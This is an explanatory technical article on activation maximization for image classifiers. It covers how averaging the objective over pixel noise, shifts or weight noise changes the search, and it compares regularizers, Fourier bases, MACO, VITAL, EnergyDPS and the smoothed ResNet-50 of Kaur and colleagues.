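# Noise-smoothed objectives in activation maximization

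## What activation maximization is and what smoothing its objective means

Activation maximization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. It searches for an input that makes a chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible. Looking at that input gives people an idea of what the part responds to. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, where the result is a picture. Researchers call both the picture and the practice of reading such pictures feature visualization. The idea has a precedent in 1950s neuroscience, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) open their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, with that experiment. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues brought the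 search to artificial networks in 2009.

On image networks, plain activation maximization usually produces a picture that looks like static, even though the network responds to it very strongly. One of the many remedies researchers have tried is to maximize the network's average response to an image under random disturbances, such as noise on the pixels, instead of its response to the image alone. Most of what this averaging can and can't do for the search follows from elementary calculus.

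### The parts of an image network

An image network is a function that takes the pixel values of an image (150,528 numbers for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before it. The weights are the adjustable constants in those computations. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, count about 4.2 million parameters in MobileNet, a small network, and about 86 million in the larger ViT-B/16. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network labels its example images well. Activation maximization starts after training has ended and does not change the weights.

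A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs. Many image networks apply the same small pattern detector at every position of the image. The neurons that share a detector form a channel, so a channel's activations make up a grid that shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly. The last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each class, such as "bee" or "bell pepper". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

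Activation maximization for a class usually maximizes the class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when other classes' logits fall. Suppose a network has two classes, both with logit 2, so each has a probability of 50%. If the search lowers the other class's logit to −2, the target's probability rises to 98% although its own logit hasn't changed. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, is a standard reference for the method. It reports that maximizing logits also produced better-looking images, but leaves open whether this is because the search can raise a probability by suppressing other classes or because the softmax is harder to optimize through.

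The last ingredient is the gradient of the chosen score with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the score would change if that value went up a little. An entry of 0.3 means that raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Because the gradient has the same shape as an image, people can display it as one. Backpropagation computes this gradient, and training uses the same method to work out how the weights should change.

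### The search

Write g(x, W) for the score, where x is the image and W stands for the weights. This function is the objective. Activation maximization looks for

x* = argmax g(x, W),

which means the image x at which g is largest, with W fixed. Nobody can try every image, so the search climbs instead. It begins somewhere and repeats the update

x ← x + η ∇g(x, W),

where ∇g is the gradient with respect to the input and η, the step size, is a small number that the researcher picks by trial.

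Nguyen and colleagues show a run on CaffeNet, a classifier trained on photographs from the ImageNet collection, with the "bell pepper" output as the target. The starting image is random coloured static. The network computes its bell pepper score for the image, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The program multiplies the gradient by the step size and adds the result to the image. The image looks almost unchanged, but its score is now slightly higher. The program repeats this on the new image until the activation passes some threshold or the allotted steps run out. (Zhu and Cangelosi allow 1,000 steps; *Feature Visualization* used 2,560.) At the end of the CaffeNet run, the network classified the image as a bell pepper, although a person sees only fine-grained noise.

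The update uses only the slope at the current image, so it tends to end at a local maximum near where it began, even if there are higher ones further away. Static comes partly from the way the networks are built, but part of it may come from this reliance on the local slope, and averaging the objective can address only that part.

### Averaging the objective

Take an image x, add independent random numbers to all its pixels, and compute the score. Do this for every possible draw of the noise and average the scores. The result is the smoothed objective:

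g_σ(x) = E[g(x + σz, W)].

Here z holds one standard normal random number per pixel value, E is the average over z, and the noise level σ sets the size of the disturbances. The formula is much older than its use on image networks. *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (Gal, Wu Fung and Haber, 2026) reviews its role in general optimization. A large σ gives a smooth function that is often easier to optimize, and the original function returns as σ shrinks to zero. The noise can also be added to the weights instead of the pixels. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021), the source of the notation g(x, W), does this and averages g(x, W′) over the altered weights W′. A random choice among several trained networks fits the same pattern.

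To climb the smoothed objective, the search needs its gradient. With a finite number of noise draws this is easy, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. Under mild conditions, which let the derivative and the average trade places, the same holds for the full average:

∇g_σ(x) = E[∇g(x + σz, W)].

The gradient of the averaged score is the average of the gradients at the noisy images. So a program that can run plain activation maximization can also run the smoothed version. It makes a few noisy copies of the current image, computes the ordinary gradient at each, averages the gradients and applies the result to the clean image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used 20 copies per step. The sampling error of this average falls as one over the square root of the number of copies, regardless of the number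 of pixels.

Even one copy per step is enough if the program draws new noise each time. A single noisy gradient may point in a poor direction, but it's right on average. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes over fifty of them, so fifty successive draws have much the same effect as fifty copies at one step. This is ordinary stochastic gradient ascent. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) treats one gradient sample per step as the usual procedure and several as a natural extension, though its analysis covers convex problems, which are much better behaved than image networks. On a network, we can expect at most that the search drifts towards a local maximum of g_σ and, with a constant step size, keeps jittering around it. Zhu and Cangelosi rely on the same logic when they shift, scale or rotate the image at random before each step. Their algorithm draws one transformation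 per step and climbs the average score over all of them.

The smoothing depends on drawing fresh noise at every step. If the program drew the noise once and reused it, it would be climbing g(x + σz, W) for one fixed z, which is the raw objective shifted sideways with all its bumps intact.

### A hill with a ripple on it

The effect is easiest to see when the "image" is a single number. Take

g(x) = cos(x) + 0.2 cos(20x).

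The first term is a broad hill with its top at x = 0. The second is a ripple with a fifth of the hill's height and twenty times its frequency. The ripple still dominates a gradient search, which responds to slope, because the ripple's steepest slope is 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 1 for the hill. A search on the raw objective that starts at x = 1 moves to the nearest crest of the ripple, at about 0.93, and stays there with a score of 0.79, although the best score is 1.2, at x = 0. There are twenty such crests in every period of the hill.

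Now add Gaussian noise and average. For a wave of frequency w,

cos(w(x + σz)) = cos(wx) cos(wσz) − sin(wx) sin(wσz).

The last term averages to zero, since positive and negative z are equally likely. The average of cos(wσz) is exp(−σ²w²/2), so the wave keeps its frequency and crest positions, but its height shrinks by that factor. Mobahi (2016), in *Closed Form for Some Gaussian Convolutions*, tabulates the result for cos(x), and a lemma in *Gaussian Variational Schemes on Bounded and Unbounded Domains* (2024) gives the same factor for sine waves of any frequency. Because the exponent depends on w², smoothing shrinks rapid waves much more than slow ones.

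| Noise level σ | Hill keeps | Ripple keeps | Steepest slope of hill | Steepest slope of ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.999 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.14 | 0.995 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

At σ = 0.2 the noise typically moves x across most of one ripple, so the crests and troughs cancel. The ripple's steepest slope drops from 4 to about 0.001, while the hill loses 2% of its height. A search from x = 1 now reaches the top. At σ = 0.1 the ripple can still trap the search near the summit, where the hill is nearly flat. At σ = 2 the noise spans a large part of the hill and lowers it to 0.14 of its original height. The top hasn't moved, but the slope is much shallower, so the random scatter of the sampled gradients is larger relative to it.

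In the same example, the true slope of the smoothed objective at x = 1 and σ = 0.2 is −0.83. Single draws of the noisy gradient scatter around that value by about 2.8, so their sign is often wrong. Averaging 20 draws reduces the scatter to about 0.6, and taking a few hundred small steps with one draw each has much the same effect.

Smoothing a cosine leaves its peaks in the same place, but smoothing can move the optimum of other functions. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018), which uses the same formula to train control programs, notes that one may hope the two optima lie close together but that there is no general guarantee. For example, a spike of height 2 and width 0.05 might lie some distance from a bell-shaped hill of height 1 and width 1. By Mobahi's formula for bell curves, noise of σ = 0.2 lowers the spike to 0.49 and the hill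 to 0.98, so a smoothed search that reaches the best point ends on the hill. Someone who regards spikes as flukes would want this result, but the smoothed search doesn't show that the network responded more strongly on the spike.

The effect of smoothing also grows with the number of dimensions. Smoothing shrinks a bell-shaped hill by a factor for each dimension, so a hill that keeps 98% of its height in one dimension keeps only 14% in 100 dimensions. An image has far more dimensions than that, so noise that looks mild in each pixel can severely flatten the objective.

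The classical way to use the formula is to start with a large noise level σ, find the optimum of the simplified function, and follow that optimum as σ shrinks. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (Mobahi, 2016) illustrates this with Ackley's function, a standard test problem whose number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of variables, and enough smoothing removes them all. One weakness, which Gal and colleagues point out, is that the average weights every disturbed copy equally, good or bad, so competing peaks can interfere with each other and blur together.

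### Averages that do something else

Several other procedures involve randomness or averaging but don't smooth the objective. One is averaging finished images. On the rippled hill, a raw search from x = 1 ends at 0.93 with a score of 0.79, and a raw search from x = 1.2 ends at 1.24 with a score of 0.51. The mean of the two end points, 1.09, lies in a trough between the crests and scores 0.27, worse than either. Averaging two finished pictures similarly produces a double exposure. The formula of Bykov and colleagues for activation maximization instead puts the average inside the argmax, which changes the function that the search climbs.

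Starting from a random image does not smooth the objective either. The program draws that noise once, then climbs the raw objective. Nguyen and colleagues report that runs from different random images often converge to similar results. They also describe a method that adds a little noise to the image at every update to get more varied pictures. That noise stays in the image and carries over to the next step. A smoothed search adds noise only to the copies of the image on which it computes gradients.

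### Smoothing an objective and blurring an image

Smoothing the objective removes rapid variation from it, but doesn't necessarily remove the fine detail that fills the noisy images, because these are two different kinds of frequency. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them. Image frequency measures how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours, so a sharp edge has a lot of high frequency and a blank wall has none. Response frequency measures how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change. Confusion between the two is widespread, according to *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024).

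Blurring acts on image frequency. Some versions of activation maximization blur the picture slightly at every step, which averages each pixel with its neighbours and wears down edges along with the noise. Smoothing the objective acts on response frequency. It averages the score of one image with the scores of nearby images, and it imposes no direct penalty on edges. A picture full of sharp edges can do very well under it, as long as slightly disturbed versions of that picture score well too. (The mathematical operation is the same in both cases, a convolution with a bell curve. One takes place across the width and height of a picture, the other across a space with one axis for every pixel value.)

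Suppose the objective is cos(v·x), where v is a fixed pattern with one number per pixel value and v·x measures how much of that pattern the image x contains. By another of Mobahi's results, the smoothed objective is the same cosine times exp(−σ²‖v‖²/2), where ‖v‖ is the overall size of the pattern. This factor doesn't depend on how the numbers in v are arranged, so smoothing shrinks the cosine equally whether v is a checkerboard or a gentle left-to-right fade of the same size.

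The limiting case is a linear objective, g(x) = v·x + b. Mean-zero noise adds nothing to v·x on average, so the smoothed objective equals the original at every noise level, and its gradient is still v. If v looks like static, each step of the search adds a little more static to the image, however much input noise is used. Bykov and colleagues likewise found, in a two-dimensional toy problem, that averaging over input noise left the gradient unchanged in regions where it was already constant, whereas noise on the weights changed it slightly.

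Many real networks are close to linear in patches, though not overall. A common building block is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a kink. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes the slope rise gradually instead. It is one half at the kink and 0.999 three noise levels above it, where the noise has almost no effect. A network made of such units is linear between the kinks, and input noise alters its gradient only when the noise is large enough to carry the image across some of them. Averaging tends to cancel jagged patterns in the gradient that change from one patch to the next, but it doesn't weaken a jagged pattern shared by all the patches within reach of the noise.

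## Raw activation maximization on GoogLeNet and the constraints that clean up its images

The first activation maximization on artificial networks did not produce static. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and tried it on small networks without convolutions. Some were trained on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, others on 12 by 12 pixel patches of nature photographs. The search started from random pixel values and adjusted them to increase the activation until it had almost stopped rising. After every step, the search rescaled the image so that its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) matched the average norm of the training images.

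Without the rescaling, some units would have no best image. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so a search could raise its activation without limit by making the pixel values larger. Among images of a fixed norm, the best one is proportional to the unit's weights. No such formula exists for deeper units, and Erhan and colleagues expected their searches to get stuck at different local maxima. They ran nine searches per unit from different random images. To their surprise, most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. Some of the third-layer patterns resembled digits, and others suggested that the unit detected corners.

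The method began to fail on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, where the search no longer settled on a single maximum. Erhan and colleagues suspected that larger images were too complex, and thought convolutional networks would probably handle them better. Convolutional networks made large images practical but also introduced the noise.

### What the search finds in GoogLeNet

*Feature Visualization* used GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, to work out what goes wrong in activation maximization. Without constraints, the search again produces noise, even with careful tuning of the step size. A long enough run also brings out some of what the channel detects in ordinary photographs, but noise still dominates the image.

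Part of the odd look comes from extreme pixel values, which can be explained with a linear unit that gives three pixels the weights 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1. If the image's norm is fixed at 1, the best image is about (0.99, 0.11, −0.11), so the two unimportant pixels stay faint. If the only rule is that each pixel must lie between −1 and 1, the best image is (1, 1, −1). Every pixel with a nonzero weight goes to its limit, so faint patterns in the weights appear at full contrast in the image. Real networks aren't linear, but they show similar symptoms. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes unrealistic colours as a common fault of earlier activation maximization images. A usual countermeasure is an α-norm, a penalty that grows steeply with pixel intensity.

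### Checkerboards in the gradient

The network itself also contributes to the noise. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image in steps of a fixed size, the stride, and computes a weighted sum at each position. Many networks use a stride of 2 in some layers, which halves the width and height of the output and saves computation. During backpropagation, each output of such a layer passes its gradient back to the pixels under its kernel, multiplied by the kernel's weights. Because the kernel moves two pixels at a time, neighbouring pixels receive gradients through different weights, and this difference repeats every two pixels across the image.

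Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Smooth Deep Saliency*. They convolve a blank 16 by 16 image with a 2 by 2 kernel, using the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2, then add up all the outputs. Every 2 by 2 block of pixels receives the gradients 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the gradient has a regular pattern with a period of two pixels even though the image is blank.

The pattern can arise even when all the weights are equal. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that with a 3 by 3 kernel and a stride of 2, some pixels lie under four kernel positions and others under only one. The extreme case is a 1 by 1 kernel with a stride of 2, which covers only a quarter of the pixels. ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used classifiers, contain such layers. According to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert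 Networks in Real-Time* (2023), only that quarter receives any gradient through these layers.

Max pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest number in each small group. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the position of that number. Odena and colleagues believed that this caused a second, less regular kind of noise, and Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) later tested the idea in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They measured the share of fine detail in the gradient at each layer of a ResNet50 and found that it jumped at every max-pooling layer. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the group, the gradient had clearly less fine detail. A second network, VGG16, gave similar results. An untrained ResNet50 showed similar jumps to the trained one, so the architecture produces this noise even without training.

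These experiments establish that shrinking layers put fine patterns into the gradient, but it is less certain how much of the noise in a finished image comes from those layers. The best evidence is a comparison by Odena and colleagues using DeepDream, a relative of activation maximization that amplifies whatever a layer responds to. The artifacts were severe when the image stayed in the same position at every step, and much weaker when its position changed from step to step. However, *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool* (2021) reports only small differences between the activation maximization images of two versions of the InceptionV3 classifier with different pooling methods, although that search also used a mask to suppress noise.

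Shrinking layers alone don't explain another result. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied the remedies from the GoogLeNet study to a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and got images with far more fine detail than photographs have. They did not see this excess in VGG, even though VGG uses max pooling. They conjecture that the remedies stop working in very deep networks. *Feature Visualization* calls strided convolution and pooling an important part of the cause in GoogLeNet, but its authors say they don't fully understand the rest.

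The remaining possible cause of the noise is the weakness behind adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change a network's answer. The procedures are related. Nguyen and colleagues note that if activation maximization starts from a photograph of a school bus and increases the score for "ostrich", it can end with an image that still looks like a bus but that the network labels an ostrich. Fel and colleagues add that noisy visualizations are less common in networks that resist adversarial changes, but this association doesn't establish what the two phenomena share. Odena and colleagues suggested, but did not investigate, that checkerboard gradients may give a few pixels outsized influence, which an attacker could exploit.

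### Penalties and blurring

The most direct remedy penalizes fine detail in the image. The search then maximizes g(x, W) − λR(x), where the regularizer R is large for images with a lot of fine detail and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If the differences are squared before they are added, a row of four pixels in a checkerboard pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has a penalty of 12, a sharp edge (−1, −1, 1, 1) has a penalty of 4, and an even slope from −1 to 1 has a penalty of about 1.3.

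Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. If each pixel becomes half its old value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, a checkerboard vanishes in one pass, while an edge of −1, −1, 1, 1 softens to −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1.

Both methods therefore make it harder to visualize a unit that detects edges, since its image needs them. *Feature Visualization* describes bilateral filters, which blur smooth areas but mostly preserve edges, as a slight improvement. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) reports clearer images from combining several mild constraints. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) got its best results from blurring plus random scaling and shifting, but some of the patterns from strided convolutions remained.

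### Searching in a Fourier basis

The program can slow the build-up of fine detail instead of penalizing it. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. The search can adjust these strengths instead of the pixels. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so *Feature Visualization* rescales the strengths to give every frequency equal energy. It also removes the correlations between the colour channels. Together, these two steps produce a decorrelated basis.

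Write the strength of a wave as w·z, where w is its typical strength in photographs and z is the number that the search adjusts. The gradient with respect to z contains a factor w, and turning the change in z back into a change in the image brings in another w. With plain gradient ascent, a wave that is typically a tenth as strong as another therefore grows a hundredth as fast for the same pull from the objective. (The GoogLeNet study used Adam, an optimizer that evens out step sizes. This brings the ratio closer to a tenth.)

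The change of basis doesn't alter the objective, so every image has the same score as before. It does change the path of the search, and therefore which local maximum the search is likely to reach. Blurring the gradient instead of the image works the same way, and fine detail can still build up if the gradient consistently points toward it. The images from the decorrelated search looked much better and developed faster. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it away from noise. Scores kept improving slowly over very long runs, so the ordinary search may not have finished. But with every other constraint switched off, the decorrelated search still seemed to produce less noise.

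### Learned priors, and the cost of strong constraints

Penalties encode simple rules about what images look like. A learned prior replaces these rules with a second network trained on photographs. In one version, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator network G turns a list of 4,096 numbers, h, into a realistic picture. The search looks for

h* = argmax g(G(h), W),

and the visualization is G(h*). The program changes only the list, so every candidate is a picture that the generator can paint. The results have natural colours and coherent objects. They are not very varied, though, and tend to resemble the real photographs that excite the unit most.

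*Feature Visualization* orders the remedies from weak to strong: no constraint, frequency penalties such as blurring, transformation robustness, learned priors, and picking real photographs from a dataset. (The Fourier basis doesn't belong in this ordering because it may not be a constraint.) Weakly constrained images depend on little besides the network, so they can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it, but they may show responses that never occur in real use. Strongly constrained images are realistic but introduce misleading correlations. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch was responsible. If a generator produced the image, a convincing feather may come from what the generator learned about birds rather than from what the classifier learned.

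### Random shifts already smooth the objective

Transformation robustness, the random shifting, scaling and rotating of the image before each step, sits in the middle of the ordering. For GoogLeNet, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Fel and colleagues write the goal of such a search as

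argmax E[g(τ(x), W)],

where τ is a random transformation. This is a smoothed objective, with shifts and rotations in place of random numbers on the pixels. Like Zhu and Cangelosi's algorithm, the one that Fel and colleagues print draws one new transformation per step.

However, shifts and pixel noise remove different parts of the gradient. A linear unit that weights four pixels by +1, −1, +1, −1 has the score x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄. Its gradient is the same checkerboard at every image, so averaging over pixel noise leaves it unchanged. If the image is shifted by one pixel, with the last pixel moved to the front, the unit receives x₄, x₁, x₂, x₃. The score becomes x₄ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃, and its gradient with respect to the original pixels is −1, +1, −1, +1. Averaging the two gradients gives zero at every pixel.

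Because the objective is linear, pixel noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the gradient. After 1,000 steps of equal size, a search with pixel noise has added the pattern 1,000 times. A search that chooses randomly between the two shifts has added and subtracted it about equally often, so the net change is typically about 32 steps' worth.

If the weights are 3, 1, 3, 1 instead, the shifted gradient is 1, 3, 1, 3 and the average is 2, 2, 2, 2. Averaging removes the checkerboard but keeps the overall preference for brightness. For a wave with a period of P pixels in a linear unit's weights, averaging over these two shifts multiplies the amplitude by cos(π/P). A period of 2 gives zero, a period of 4 keeps 71% and a period of 16 keeps 98%. Averaging over shifts therefore blurs a linear unit's gradient, which pixel noise cannot do.

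Edges can survive averaging over shifts of up to 16 pixels when the objective is a channel, because the channel's detector operates at every position. When the image moves, the activations move with it and their sum hardly changes. With a single linear unit, the same averaging would blur away nearly everything. Suppose that the channel's score has one part that shifting leaves unchanged and another that depends on how the image lines up with the pixel grid. The gradient of the first part moves with the image, so averaging preserves it, including its sharp edges. The gradient of the second part, which contains the checkerboards from strided layers, changes relative to the image with each shift and tends to cancel. This matches the weaker artifacts that Odena and colleagues saw when they moved the image between steps.

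Averaging over shifts has limits too. If the score rippled as the total brightness of the image changed, averaging over shifts wouldn't remove the ripple, because shifting doesn't change the total. Pixel noise could flatten it if the noise were large enough. Averaging over shifts also suppresses real preferences along with artifacts. For example, a unit that had learned to detect a one-pixel checkerboard at a fixed position would lose its pattern.

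Averaging can also change the function a great deal. Herdt and colleagues built the average into the network, so that each strided layer after the first processed four shifted copies of its input and returned the mean of the outputs. This removes the checkerboard from the gradient, but ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 53.3%, while ResNet50 lost only about three points. They could avoid the loss by averaging only the gradients during the backward pass, but the result is no longer the gradient of the original network.

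### Fixing the spectrum: MACO

Later methods constrain the image in other ways, partly because the GoogLeNet recipe worked poorly on newer networks. MACO, a method by Fel and colleagues, also describes the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and changes only the phases, so the search can move fine detail around but can't increase its total amount. This choice is based on experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase.

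MACO still smooths its objective. At every step, it crops the image at random, keeping about a quarter of it on average, and adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel. The researchers removed the crops and the noise in turn on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and reported the logit and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of a separate network's representations of two sets of images. A lower FID means the visualizations are more like photographs.

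| Search on FlexiViT | Logit reached | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops and pixel noise | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| Pixel noise only | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| Neither | 11.7 | 324.5 |

Without the averaging, the search reaches a logit more than twice as high, but its images look less like photographs. A smoothed objective should have this effect, since it favors images whose scores stay high under the disturbances. The crops mattered more to realism than the noise did. The table shows the effect of noise only in a search without crops, so the effect of combining the two is unknown.

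Fel and colleagues also tested the images on six other classifiers. MobileNet recognized the intended class in 93% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, compared with 36% of images made with the Fourier method of the GoogLeNet study, and MACO also did better in all the other comparisons. They warn that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network. If a network relies on some unnatural fine texture, an accurate image of it may need a spectrum that no photograph has, and MACO rules out such images.

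### Matching real photographs: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing an activation. It takes real images of a class, or real image patches that strongly excite a neuron, and records the distribution of activations in each channel of several layers. It then adjusts the new image until its activations have a similar distribution. To do this, it sorts both sets of activations and moves the new image's largest value towards the largest real one, the second largest towards the second largest, and so on. An image that repeats the same dog's eye twenty times has too many high activations in a channel that responds to eyes, so the optimization moves away from it.

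The percentages below give how often the network under study, and separately the image-and-text model CLIP, assigned the finished image to the intended class.

| Method | ResNet50 itself | CLIP on ResNet50's images | ViT-L-32 itself | CLIP on ViT-L-32's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |

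In the same test, CLIP's accuracy on real photographs was 69.1% for the ResNet50 comparison and 65.8% for the ViT-L-32 one. The Fourier and MACO images come from a search for a high class logit, but they are often not classified as their target class because another class can have a higher one. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a search for "hartebeest" that also strongly excites "impala", a similar-looking antelope.

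VITAL's lead is large, but the comparison is uneven. VITAL uses photographs of the class it depicts, which places it near the strong end of the ordering, and resemblance to photographs is partly built into its objective. Using real images also introduces correlated backgrounds, such as grass behind an animal. For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target neuron. Whether people learn more about a network from such images is a separate question, which both they and Fel's team tested with human participants.

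### Sampling instead of maximizing: EnergyDPS

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to using hand-made constraints at all. Maximizing g(x, W) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(g(x, W)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as a crude model of what images look like. If R is total variation, this factor favours smooth images, so the visualization mixes that preference with whatever the network responds to, and a viewer can't easily tell the two apart. They also object to looking for a single best image, because in high dimensions the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike its typical samples.

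Their alternative starts from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and makes images with a high activation more likely:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β g(x, W)).

Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to p(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The number β sets how strongly the activation counts. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image through many small denoising steps. At each step, the method predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation at that image and uses it to nudge the sample.

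Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, after tuning both to similar activations (16.2 and 16.5). Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made which images. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. EnergyDPS also scored higher on an automatic measure of image quality, at 0.58 against 0.42.

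Both methods reached similar activations, so a stronger response doesn't explain the higher ratings. The diffusion model may explain part of them, because it is a learned prior over natural images. Fel's team and Görgün's both avoid learned priors because, they argue, nobody can then tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study. Zhou and colleagues concede that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. EnergyDPS is also slower than a direct search and needs more memory.

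## Gaussian noise on the input: the smoothed ResNet-50 of 2019

Researchers used the same average to clean up attribution maps before anyone used it to smooth an activation maximization search with pixel noise. An attribution map shows which pixels of a given image mattered to a network's output. The simplest kind is a picture of the gradient of the class score, and for ordinary classifiers it is full of speckle. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the gradient changes sharply over distances too small to see. They took a photograph and a slightly noisy copy that looked identical, then plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the straight line between the two images. The derivatives varied widely, although the network classified every image on the line correctly.

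If those swings mean nothing, a local average should be more informative than the gradient at one point. SmoothGrad therefore adds fresh Gaussian noise to n copies of the photograph and displays the mean of their gradients:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇g(x + σzᵢ, W).

A noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps on the classifier Inception v3, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map is. Among 200 images, they saw the largest improvement where an object stood against a uniform background. They couldn't explain this, and acknowledged that the noise might work by affecting textures in some way rather than by cancelling fluctuations.

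M(x) is a sampled estimate of the gradient of the smoothed objective. SmoothGrad computes it once for a real photograph, without changing the photograph. Adding the averaged gradient to the image and repeating the process turns SmoothGrad into activation maximization.

### A defence built from noise

Kaur and colleagues did this in 2019, but they came to it from research on adversarial examples. Their starting point was randomized smoothing, a defence that feeds many noisy copies of an image to a network (the base network), averages the class probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. Two images that differ only slightly have almost the same cloud of noisy copies around them, so their averages can't differ much. If the top class averages p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change to the image shorter than

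(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Length here is the norm of the change, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the guaranteed radius is 0.73. The formula holds for any base network, but a network that can't recognize noisy images will rarely produce a p₁ far above p₂. The original recipe therefore trains the base network on noisy images.

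The other common defence is adversarial training, which alters the training images in the most damaging way it can find and teaches the network to label them correctly. Earlier researchers had noticed that activation maximization on such networks produces images that look like the target class, even without a regularizer. This property is called perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur and colleagues wanted to know whether robust classifiers in general have it or only adversarially trained ones. Randomized smoothing let them test this because it produces a robust classifier without adversarial training.

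### The search

They started from a photograph x₀, chose a target class with logit g, and looked for

x* = argmax E[g(x + σz, W)], subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ 40.

The base network was an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on images with Gaussian noise. In the main experiments σ was 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, so the noise was two and a half to five times as strong as SmoothGrad's. The search ran for 300 steps, with 20 noisy copies per step and a step size of 0.7. Whenever the image was at a distance of more than 40 from the photograph, the program pulled it back to 40.

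A distance of 40, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, is a typical change of 0.10 per value. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy typically lies about 194 away from the clean image, nearly five times the maximum distance the search can move. The search therefore runs the network only on heavily noised copies of the image it is optimizing.

This objective differs slightly from the defence, which averages probabilities rather than logits. Kaur and colleagues also tried maximizing the logarithm of the average probability, but the images looked less like the target class. That objective is also harder to optimize because the logarithm of a sampled average is biased, whereas a sampled average of logit gradients is unbiased for any number of noisy copies.

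The search produced recognizable features of the target class with the smoothed network and with an adversarially trained one, but only a grainy version of the starting photograph with an ordinary ResNet-50 and no noise. Kaur and colleagues also generated images starting from a random draw with the same average colours and pixel correlations as images of the class. The results resembled the class but often lacked coherence. For example, one "solar dish" image contained several overlapping dishes.

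The difference is easy to see in the printed images, many of which pair randomly chosen photographs with randomly chosen classes. But these images are the only evidence, with no human ratings or numerical measure of quality.

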